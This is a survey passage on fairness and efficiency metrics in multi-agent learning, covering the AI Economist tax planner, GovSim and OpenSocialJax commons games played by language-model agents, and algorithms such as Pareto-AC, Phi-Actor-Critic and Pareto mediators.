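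In a 2026 simulation by Oin and colleagues, individuals in a network share overlapping local pools, and the maximum size of each pool rises with the square of its number of contributors. This rule makes each contributor valuable, since losing one of four contributors lowers the maximum by 44%. Individuals whose resources fall too low cannot contribute at all. Cooperation collapsed under equal division. Proportional division kept only about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, while a learned planner achieved almost full cooperation with a coefficient of about 0.3. The simulated individuals tend to copy more successful neighbours, so the results do not show how people would respond.

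### The AI Economist and equality times productivity

A planner's objective can also include equality from the start. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy with four or ten agents. The agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Each agent learns to maximise a utility that rises with its coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with its labour. The planner sets the tax rates each year, and the agents share the revenue equally.

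In one version, the planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is the agents' total income in coins. Equality is the corrected metric that Wei and colleagues also use. For four agents with coins C₁ to C₄, from poorest to richest, the product works out as

2C₁ + (4/3)C₂ + (2/3)C₃ + 0 × C₄

A coin for the poorest agent therefore counts three times as much as one for the second-richest, and a coin for the richest adds nothing to the product. With two agents, the product is twice the lower income, so it ranks outcomes as maximin does.

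A Pareto improvement in coins, in which some agents gain and none lose, never lowers the product but may leave it unchanged. Both (10, 10, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 10, 30) score 40, so the planner's score would not change if it destroyed the richest agent's 20 extra coins. Sharing them equally among all four agents would raise the score to 60, with each agent holding 15.

*On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient* (Stark, 2025) starts from Amartya Sen's description of the coefficient as total stress from income differences divided by total income. Multiplying total income by one minus the coefficient then gives total income minus total stress. The corrected metric gives stress slightly more weight, just enough that a gain to the richest agent leaves the score unchanged. With any more weight, such a gain would lower the score. Some people might accept that, and *Efficiency Criteria and the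 Sen-type Social Welfare Function* questions whether a welfare function should have to count every rise in someone's income as an improvement.

The product can fall after a Pareto improvement in the agents' utility, because it leaves out labour. If every agent earned one coin less but worked far less, all of them could be better off, yet the product would be lower.

The economy without taxes always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. In the first version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. These figures imply that the product of equality and productivity rose by about 31%. Total income fell, so the change was not a Pareto improvement in coins.

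Zheng and colleagues also compared the planner with a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a world where the agents could move freely, the learned taxes raised the product by more than 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten. With four agents, the learned rates were highest on middle incomes. The agents reduced their taxes by moving income between years, but the planner still did better than the formula.

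The untaxed economy also shows why being needed does not ensure an equal share. Low-skilled agents mostly gathered wood and stone, which high-skilled agents bought to build houses. The builders depended on the gatherers but had to pay them only the market price. Redistribution made incomes more equal but lowered the total by weakening the incentive to work, whereas keeping more players active in the pool game raised the total.

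The size of that trade-off depends on how strongly people respond to taxes. Tacchetti and colleagues note that simulated agents may respond differently from people, and that the learned tax rates, which reached 80% on lower incomes, would be hard to defend politically.

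## Language-model agents sharing a common resource

In the pool game, an allocator decided how much each person could take. A group of language models can play a similar game with no allocator and no training on it. Each model receives the rules as text, exchanges messages about them with the others and outputs a request for an amount of the resource. Researchers score these groups with measures adapted from the Harvest experiments. Newer models often avoid depleting a simple shared resource, but some do so by taking far less than they could, and in other groups most members starve in the game.

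### GovSim and its scores

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing scenario, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The simulation then reveals the catches, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything more.

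The other two scenarios have the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of the water in a river.

When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, without reducing the next month's stock. Piatti and colleagues call this amount the sustainability threshold. They follow the 2017 Harvest study in using several scores:

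- Survival time is the number of months the resource lasts, and survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12.
- Total gain is one agent's catch over the whole run. The published tables give the average over agents.
- Efficiency is the group's catch divided by 600 tons, the best steady harvest over 12 months, with a maximum of 1.
- Equality is the Harvest metric, calculated from the agents' catches.
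- Over-use is the share of individual decisions that exceed the threshold.

Average gain and efficiency measure the same thing in different units, except that efficiency is capped at 1. A group could catch 650 tons by taking 50 a month and emptying the lake in the last month, but its efficiency would still be 1.

Over-use is harder to interpret because the published formula compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. If five agents each take 20 tons, they empty the lake in a month, yet over-use is zero because none exceeds the 50-ton threshold. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, report 100% over-use for a group whose members each caught 20 tons, which fits a limit of 10 tons per agent. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, applied the formula as published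 and found that over-use never exceeded 1.08%, then replaced the measure with the share of rounds in which the group as a whole took too much. Over-use figures from different papers are therefore not comparable.

### Three groups that the scores rank differently

Suppose three groups of five agents fish the same lake in different ways. The over-use column uses a limit of 10 tons per agent.

| Group | Monthly catches | Months survived | Total catch | Lowest individual catch | Equality | Over-use |
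|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 each | 12 | 60 | 12 | 1 | 0% |
| One dominant agent | 46, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 600 | 12 | 0.28 | 20% |
| Equal rush | 20 each, once | 1 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 100% |

Total catch and Nash welfare both rank the group with the dominant agent first. Maximin ranks the equal rush first, although that group destroyed the lake. The cautious group has the best or joint-best score on survival, equality and over-use, but it is the only one of the three that is Pareto-dominated. Every agent in the equal rush catches 8 tons more than in the cautious group. In the group with the dominant agent, one agent catches 540 tons more than in the cautious group and the other four catch the same.

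These comparisons count only fish caught within the 12 months. If anyone needs the lake afterwards, its collapse does further harm that the catch totals don't include.

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) reports similar contrasts among simple learning agents, without language models, trained in the GovSim fishery. Two groups of five agents learned from the team's average catch, which is equivalent to training on total reward, but explored at different rates. In both groups, the fishery lasted 12 months. Agents in one group caught an average of 2 tons each, with an equality of 0.84, while agents in the other caught 113 tons each, with an equality of 0.70. A third group, whose agents learned from their own catches, emptied the lake in the first month. These agents caught an average of 20 tons each and had the highest equality of the three groups, at 0.90.

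Some later studies use fewer scores or merge them. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines five GovSim scores into one index that gives most weight to survival and low over-use, which favours cautious groups. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores GovSim groups on survival and total gain. Total gain rose from 207 to 400 with a different reasoning prompt, but without an equality score the result does not show who received the increase.

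### GovSim results since 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, and most of the smaller ones exhausted the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, with an efficiency of 55% and an equality of 0.94. Discussion helped agents limit their use, and without it, agents based on the stronger models overused the resource by 22%.

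High equality was common even among groups that failed. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents never got past the first month, yet their equality score was 0.91. Five copies of one model, given nearly the same prompt, tend to ask for similar amounts, so equal catches are weak evidence of a concern for fairness.

When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit, the average gain fell from 66 to 35 and equality fell from 0.94 to 0.72.

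By 2025, some models could manage the lake almost perfectly. In the reproduction by Curvo and colleagues, which covered only the fishing scenario, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 caught 119 of a possible 120 tons each. Agents running on GPT-4o also survived every run but caught only 71 tons each, so they were like the cautious group, though less extreme.

Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings do not cover that. With the lake's capacity held at 100 tons, at least one agent survived to the end in 72.5% of runs, but all of them survived in only 52.5%.

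With GPT-5.4 Mini, all five agents survived every run, with perfect equality and 70% efficiency. This is the result if each agent takes only the required 7 tons. All five would have done better if each had taken 10 tons.

Groups of Mistral Large 3 agents never overfished the lake, and its fish population always survived, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents remained at the end. The groups caught 59% of the sustainable harvest, and feeding all five agents would have taken 70%, so agents starved even though the lake could have fed them all. Equality was still 0.79, partly because agents that dropped out kept the catches they had already made.

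Rehm also let agents propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. With a full-sized lake, the share of runs without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Groups of Qwen 3.5 122B agents with laws reached full efficiency and almost perfect equality.

In the hardest version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. Under ordinary voting, 2.5% of runs reached the end without starvation. Letting the models reason at greater length raised this to 27.5%, as did giving the group a reserve of 100 units. But in all eleven successful runs with longer reasoning, the group had removed members. The score does not count removal as starvation, so a group can do well on survival by excluding some of its members, as in Harvest. With the reserve, ten of the eleven successful groups kept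 all five agents.

### Unequal power over the pool

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four language-model agents share a pool of up to $120. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. The group therefore earns a dollar from each dollar left in the pool (25 cents per agent), but only 33 cents from each dollar taken. The game is a social dilemma because an individual agent still earns more by taking a dollar (33 cents) than by leaving it (25 cents).

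Total payoff is highest if nobody takes anything, but the study's efficiency score, adapted from GovSim, rises with the amount taken, up to an average of $60 a round. The two measures can therefore rank two models in opposite orders. When all four agents had equal power, GPT-4o groups had a total payoff of 1,052 and an efficiency of 0.81, while GPT-5 groups had a total payoff of 925 and an efficiency of 1.

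In another version, one agent is a king that moves last and can take everything left in the pool. Across eleven models, the survival rate fell by 73% and equality by 15%. GPT-5 groups, which had always lasted 12 rounds, now lasted fewer than four, and their total payoff fell to 185. GPT-4o groups still survived every run.

### Fewer cleaners in OpenSocialJax

Agents in GovSim know the rules of their lake. In *OpenSocialJax*, published in October 2026, they have to discover some of the rules by playing. The benchmark has two games:

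- OpenCleanup extends Cleanup. To make a cleaning tool, an agent picks up two basic tools in the right order, and only 7 of the 16 possible orders produce a tool that works. Dark waste needs lightening twice before an agent can clear it.
- OpenHarvest extends Harvest. An apple's colour and ripeness determine both how many points it is worth and how quickly another grows in its place.

Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps with the same hidden rules. They cannot talk to one another, but each carries its own notes from one trial to the next. Each agent's instructions define its score as the number of apples, or points from apples, that it collects itself. The study used three sets of hidden rules per game and tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B.

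The study measures how widely agents share the cleaning with the effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of the agents' squared shares of the work. This number is 5 when five agents clean equally, and about 1.5 when one agent does 80% of the cleaning and the other four do 5% each. In OpenCleanup, it fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which was slow to learn how to make the tools.

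Some agents stopped cleaning after a successful trial. One wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Agents see only their own harvests, so they may underestimate how much those harvests depend on the cleaners. In the second trial of one GPT-6-Luna run, an agent ate 39 apples without entering the river, while another cleared 49 cells of waste and ate none.

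Total reward would have revealed the change for some models but not others. Returns fell with GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, as they did with GPT-6-Sol. Returns did not fall with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4, so a chart of total reward would not have shown that fewer agents were doing the work. Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first because its agents had learned the tools, so a comparison that starts from the first trial could hide a later decline.

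Total reward was most misleading when five different models played together. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. However, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it had among copies of itself. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

In OpenHarvest, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 teams made the apples last longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 for Gemma 4. Claude agents also earned more points per apple (0.84 against 0.61) because they more often ate apples at their most valuable stage. These figures imply that each Claude agent ate roughly 16 apples and each Gemma agent roughly 14, so most of the difference in total reward came from choosing better apples rather than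 eating more of them. Choosing better apples requires knowing the hidden payoffs and having some patience.

### When the reward is a number in a prompt

In the earlier experiments, agents were trained on reward, so their final behaviour showed the effects of that incentive, apart from any effects of imperfect learning. In GovSim and OpenSocialJax, the language models' parameters stay fixed during play. The models read their reward as a number in the text, and it affects their choices only through their instructions, their earlier training and the notes they write.

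A language-model agent may not be trying to maximise its own score. For one experiment, OpenSocialJax created cooperators and defectors by instructing some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. An agent following the first instruction may be aiming for an outcome in which it eats fewer apples. A Pareto comparison of apples then describes how the agents divided the food, but not which outcome each agent was pursuing.

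Low scores can also come from misunderstanding. Across the models that Piatti and colleagues tested, accuracy at choosing a sustainable harvest, measured in isolation, explained 92% of the variation in survival time. When they added a sentence warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, average survival time rose by four months. In the reproduction, the same addition raised GPT-4o-mini's survival time from one month to 12 and its harvest per agent from 20 tons to 120. The sentence may have made the agents more willing to hold back, but it also gave them the sustainable limit.

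Agents that can calculate a sustainable level of extraction do not always keep to it. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, GPT-4o-mini answered every test question about sustainable extraction correctly, yet its groups collapsed in the first round when one agent was king.

Rewording a game can change the result even when the arithmetic stays the same. Curvo and colleagues reworded the fishery as a house where agents had to remove trash. Groups of Llama-2-13B agents had emptied the lake in the first month, but they lasted all 12 months in the house version. In Rehm's fishery, under the worst scarcity, agents given a sentence about duty to the community voted 91% of the time for a law that would remove them, compared with 2.5% of the time when the sentence was about self-interest.

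A model's behavior also depends on the other players, so its survival rate among copies of itself is a poor guide to how it would behave in a mixed group. In OpenHarvest, Claude Opus 5.5 left some apples to regrow when it played among copies of itself. Among other models, it soon stopped leaving them, noting that they mostly went to its rivals, and its return fell to their level. In GovSim, one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents reduced its catch after the agents discussed the lake, and the group survived all 12 months. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake collapsed in the first month, before the discussion could help.

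## Learning algorithms that aim for Pareto efficiency

Most of the methods described so far train agents on their own rewards, on total reward or on a fairness objective, and Pareto efficiency is used only to evaluate the result. Baumann (2022) argues in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that Pareto efficiency should be a key goal of learning whenever agents' interests partly conflict. Some newer algorithms have "Pareto" in their names, but they either work only where all agents want the same outcome or use another rule, usually total reward, to choose among outcomes.

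### Efficiency as a minimum standard

Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by whether it converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Baumann objects that equilibria are often bad for everyone, like mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He proposes that agents should converge to a Pareto-efficient equilibrium if the game has one. Some games don't, including a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is both the only equilibrium and the only inefficient outcome.

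Baumann prefers this standard partly because it is weak enough to be realistic and requires only that agents leave no "easy wins" unused. The standard is even weaker than he suggests. An agent that keeps cooperating reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome even with a partner that always defects, which he writes is impossible. If the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5, any other outcome would give the defector less, so this one is efficient, although it is not an equilibrium.

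He also considers the stronger goal of reaching the equilibrium with the highest welfare, measured by total reward or another welfare function. He expects this to be hard when agents disagree about fairness. He says such an equilibrium is always Pareto-efficient, but this is true only in comparison with other equilibria. In the first section's game of Chicken, the equilibrium with the highest total reward is the randomised one, which is Pareto-inefficient.

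Other researchers who rejected Nash equilibrium as a goal replaced it with total reward. *SA-IGA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the socially optimal outcome as the one with the highest total reward. Each agent weighs its own payoff against the group average, and gives the average more weight when its own payoff is above it. Baumann also uses total reward in his own experiments, where a planning agent learns to give rewards and penalties to other learners.

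### Assuming that the others will help

Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study games in which learning agents miss an outcome that all of them prefer. One example is this stag hunt:

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

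At the start of training, the agents act almost at random. If an agent's partner chooses each action half the time, hunting stag earns the agent 2 on average and hunting hare earns 2.5. Each agent therefore shifts towards hare, which makes stag even less attractive to the other, and both settle on hare, earning 2 each. Stag earns more than hare only if the partner chooses stag more than two thirds of the time.

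The algorithm, Pareto-AC, changes the values from which each agent learns:

1. A critic, which is a network that estimates returns, learns what every combination of actions is worth to the agent.
2. For each of its own actions, the agent takes the value of the best combination containing it, as if the others would act to maximise this agent's return.
3. The agent makes actions with higher values on this optimistic measure more likely.

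In the stag hunt, each agent now values stag at 4 and hare at 3, regardless of how its partner has behaved. Both agents therefore choose stag, so their optimism about each other is correct.

Christianos and colleagues tested the algorithm on all 21 structurally distinct games with two agents, two actions each and a shared favourite outcome. It reached the Pareto-efficient equilibrium in every run. However, 15 of these games have only one equilibrium, and two simpler methods reliably solved all but three of the games. Those three resemble the stag hunt.

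The advantage was clearer in larger games that penalise failed cooperation. In one game, two agents must push a boulder together and lose reward if either pushes alone. Pareto-AC earned more than any other method, although its returns were negative for the first half of training because the agents kept trying to push together. In a two-agent foraging game, a successful joint attempt brought a reward of 1 and a failed one brought a penalty of 0.6. Only Pareto-AC and an approximation of it that needs less computation earned much more than zero. Large groups require the approximation, since ten agents with four actions each have over a million combinations of actions.

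Christianos and colleagues call the games that suit this method no-conflict games. In these games, the same joint policies maximise every agent's return. Switching to one of them from any other joint policy would make every agent better off, so they are the only Pareto-efficient ones. They also have the highest total reward and the highest minimum return. Maximising total reward therefore leads to the same joint policies as aiming for Pareto efficiency.

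Optimism about a partner's actions may not be enough for agents to coordinate. In one game, two agents receive 10 for coordinating on either of two outcomes and a penalty of 100 if their choices mismatch. The actions leading to those outcomes have the same optimistic value, so an agent can't use these values to match its partner's choice. Pareto-AC still learned to coordinate, which Christianos and colleagues attribute to its policy network. Friends Q-learning, an older method with the same optimistic assumption, sometimes ended in the mismatch.

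The same assumption fails badly in Chicken, where the drivers prefer different outcomes. A driver who expects the other to help values going straight at 7 and swerving at 6. Both therefore go straight and get 0, which is the worst outcome for each driver and the only one of the four that is Pareto inefficient.

### Stable outcomes with a high total

*Phi-Actor-Critic*, published in June 2026, applies to games with conflicting interests. Its subtitle describes the goal as "Pareto-Efficient Correlated Equilibria". In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal, such as the coin in the battle of the sexes, recommends an action to each agent, and no agent can gain by choosing a different action.

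The algorithm uses agents' regret to estimate how far they are from this condition. For each action an agent could have taken instead, regret is the extra return that action would have earned, or zero if it would have earned no more. A critic predicts these amounts. Training maximises the sum of the agents' expected returns while limiting each agent's regret. The limit was 0.15 in the experiments. When an agent's regret exceeds the limit, the penalty on that regret grows.

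The regret limit determines which outcomes count as stable, and the objective is to maximise total reward among them. Pareto efficiency is not part of the objective. Maximising total reward over only the stable outcomes does not guarantee efficiency, whereas maximising it over all feasible outcomes would.

The study's version of Chicken shows the difference. Each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. In the correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward, a signal recommends each of the three outcomes without a crash a third of the time. Each driver averages 2.67, for a total of 5.33. If the signal recommended mutual swerving more often, a driver told to swerve would gain by going straight.

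Both drivers would prefer (3, 3), so this equilibrium is inefficient. The one-sided outcome (4, 1) is an efficient equilibrium, but its total is only 5. An exact version of the selection rule would therefore choose the inefficient equilibrium over the efficient one.

In training, the algorithm reached balanced coordination in Chicken, while other methods often moved towards one-sided or unstable outcomes. The study treats the one-sided outcomes as failures, which makes sense if the goal is total reward or fairness, but not if it is Pareto efficiency. In a stag hunt, the algorithm reached the better equilibrium, while the others tended towards the safe one.

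It also reached mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as did QMIX, one of the comparison methods. In a single round, mutual cooperation is not a correlated equilibrium, because either agent would gain 2 by defecting. It can be stable in repeated play if agents punish defection, but the study does not test whether its agents learned to do so.

The results in Harvest, averaged over five runs, were:

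| Method | Total reward | Gini coefficient | Total × equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134 | 0.26 | 99 |
| MAPPO | 117 | 0.18 | 95 |
| QMIX | 94 | 0.40 | 59 |

The algorithm collected 15% more apples than MAPPO but divided them less equally. Its lead on the combined score is smaller than the standard deviation across MAPPO's runs (7.6). These group scores don't show whether every agent did better than under MAPPO.

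It is also unclear how much the regret limit contributes. When the researchers removed it in a game of tag, average reward fell from 12.6 to 10.9, with a standard deviation of about 7, and total regret rose by only 6%.

### Confusing efficiency with the sum

The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) confuses Pareto efficiency with maximizing total reward. It correctly defines a Pareto-efficient outcome as one that no other outcome dominates, but then says that Pareto efficiency "focuses on maximizing overall welfare", which it defines as the sum of the agents' utilities.

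Their definition does not mention the sum of rewards, and the one-sided outcomes in Chicken are efficient without maximising that sum. The survey also describes a Pareto improvement as a change that makes an outcome "more Pareto efficient", but an outcome is either efficient or not. A Pareto improvement can lead to another inefficient outcome.

Huh and Mohapatra rightly warn that an efficient outcome may be unfair, but they attribute this to the pursuit of the highest total. An efficient outcome can be unfair and also have a very low total, as when the red player takes every coin in Coins. Equating Pareto efficiency with the highest total also assumes that rewards share a common unit, which Pareto efficiency does not require.

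*Provably Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) describes the relationship more accurately. Policies that maximise the average reward belong to the Pareto-efficient set, and so do policies that maximise any single agent's reward. (The second part needs a tie-break in favour of the other agents.)

### No direction along the frontier

Pareto efficiency gives only a partial ordering, so it leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. Stastny and colleagues illustrate the problem with an unequal battle of the sexes, in which the two ways of coordinating give rewards of (4, 1) and (2, 2), and failing to coordinate gives both agents nothing. Three common criteria each select a different efficient equilibrium. Total reward selects (4, 1), maximin selects (2, 2), and Nash welfare selects a shared coin toss between them, which gives (3, 1.5) on average.

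Requiring impartiality narrows the choice among efficient equilibria a little. Stastny and colleagues compare two with rewards of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Swapping the agents' rewards in the first gives (10, 15), which is better than (1, 11) for both agents. Any rule that ignores who gets which reward and favours Pareto improvements must therefore prefer (15, 10). But this conclusion depends on comparing one agent's reward with the other's, so changing the scale of one agent's rewards can change the choice. Multiplying the first agent's rewards by 20 gives (300, 10) and (20, 11), and maximin, which is impartial, would choose the second.

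*Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) describes a method that takes a weighted average of the gradients of several objectives, choosing the weights that make the average as short as possible. A small step in the direction of this average improves every objective. When the average is zero, no direction improves every objective, and the method stops.

In the unequal version of Coins, suppose the agents can change only how many green coins red takes. If the weights are 1/4 on green and 3/4 on red, green's weighted losses cancel red's weighted gains. The update is then zero at (15, 1), (9, 3) and (4.5, 4.5), so the method stays at whichever it reaches first.

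The stopping point depends on where training began. According to *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025), a step in this direction improves all objectives by the same amount. Suppose two agents can share up to 10 points. Equal improvements lead from (0, 0) to (5, 5), but from (4, 0) to (7, 3). If the designer records the second agent's reward in quarter points, equal improvements in the recorded rewards lead from (0, 0) to 8 points for the first agent and 2 for the second. The initial policies and the units, which nobody chose for this purpose, therefore determine the division.

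### Weights and bargaining solutions

A designer can instead explicitly choose the rule for selecting among Pareto-efficient outcomes. The simplest rule is to maximise a weighted sum of the agents' rewards. The designer must decide how much weight each agent gets, and the method cannot single out a point in the middle of a flat stretch of the Pareto frontier.

Bargaining solutions measure each agent's gain over a fallback, such as the disagreement value discussed earlier. Garrido-Merchán compares three of them. The Nash solution maximises the product of these gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain.

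In his example, two agents divide a pie and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first agent's reward is its share, and the second's is the square root of its share. Total reward is included for comparison:

| Rule | First agent's share | First agent's share if the second's rewards double |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 75% | 0% |
| Nash | 67% | 67% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62% | 62% |
| Egalitarian | 62% | 83% |

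The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the units in which the designer records each agent's reward, but they can still select different outcomes. Garrido-Merchán says the choice between them is one "of axiom rather than of optimiser", so a better learning algorithm cannot settle it. All three solutions also need a fallback, which he notes designers usually leave implicit. Baumann warns that cooperation can break down if one agent considers the Nash solution fair and another the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

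### Improvement over a baseline

A more modest requirement is that every agent should do at least as well as it would have done otherwise. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, build this into a mediator that acts for any agent that chooses to delegate:

1. Each agent submits an action and says whether it delegates.
2. The mediator works out what every agent would earn from the submitted actions.
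3. If at least two agents delegate, it considers the outcomes that it can bring about without leaving any of them worse off than that.
4. It picks the one with the highest total reward for the agents that delegated.

The last step thus uses total reward again, but a higher total can no longer justify a loss to an agent that delegated. With two agents, delegating is never worse than submitting the same action without delegating.

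The mediator works well in Chicken. If both drivers delegate and submit "straight", it replaces the crash with (6, 6). If only one submits "straight", the outcome is already efficient, so the mediator leaves it at (7, 2). Submitting "straight" therefore earns a driver 6 instead of 2 if the other submits "straight", and 7 instead of 6 if the other submits "swerve", so both submit "straight". Drivers can use the threat of a crash to bargain, but this is safe only if both delegate.

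McAleer and colleagues also tested a mediator in two-agent Cleanup. If both agents delegated at the start of an episode, the mediator ran a joint policy trained on total reward. It did not check whether each agent would do at least as well as before, but the agents could protect themselves by refusing to delegate. Both learned to delegate every time, and the average reward and the lower of the two rewards were much higher than without a mediator.

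Letting agents choose whether to delegate also helps when the mediator has the wrong rewards. In a simulation of restaurant bookings where the platform had only partial information about what diners wanted, voluntary delegation produced a higher total reward than a central planner that assigned everyone a table.

The baseline can also come from training. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first lets the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, then maximises the product of their gains over that equilibrium. In Chicken, the result depends heavily on which equilibrium the first stage reaches. Both drivers can improve to (6, 6) from the randomised equilibrium, but no outcome is better for both than (7, 2), so the driver who swerves there still gets 2.

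The agents may also disagree about the baseline. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will see an improvement in tossing a fair coin to decide who swerves. Each driver also has a reason to claim to expect this, even if they don't.

One approach is to improve every possible outcome without predicting which one will occur. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies this idea to an outsider who decides which game others will play.

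In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, each player receives −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player receives 1 and the other receives 5. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a reward of 8 and player 2 a reward of 0. Player 2 would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it a higher reward.

Before playing, the two players agree to treat "dare" and "swerve" as tokens, and commit to real actions and payments for each combination of tokens. If player 1 picks "dare" and player 2 picks "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3, so player 1 still gets 5 and player 2 gets 3 instead of 1. With similar commitments, each player gets 4 if both pick "swerve" and loses only 2 if both pick "dare".

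Every original payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. This doesn't change either player's incentives, so both should choose as they would have in the original game. Whatever they choose, neither is worse off than in the original game, and they don't have to agree on what would have happened in it.

The result may still be inefficient, since both can pick "dare" and lose 2. Some games also leave no room for such an agreement. In the first section's version of Chicken, (6, 6) already has the highest total, so its payoffs have to stay the same even if the drivers can pay each other. The only rescaling that keeps 6 fixed without lowering 7 or 2 changes nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an improvement becomes possible in almost any game that is not constant-sum if an outside party buys a contract whose value depends on the tokens.
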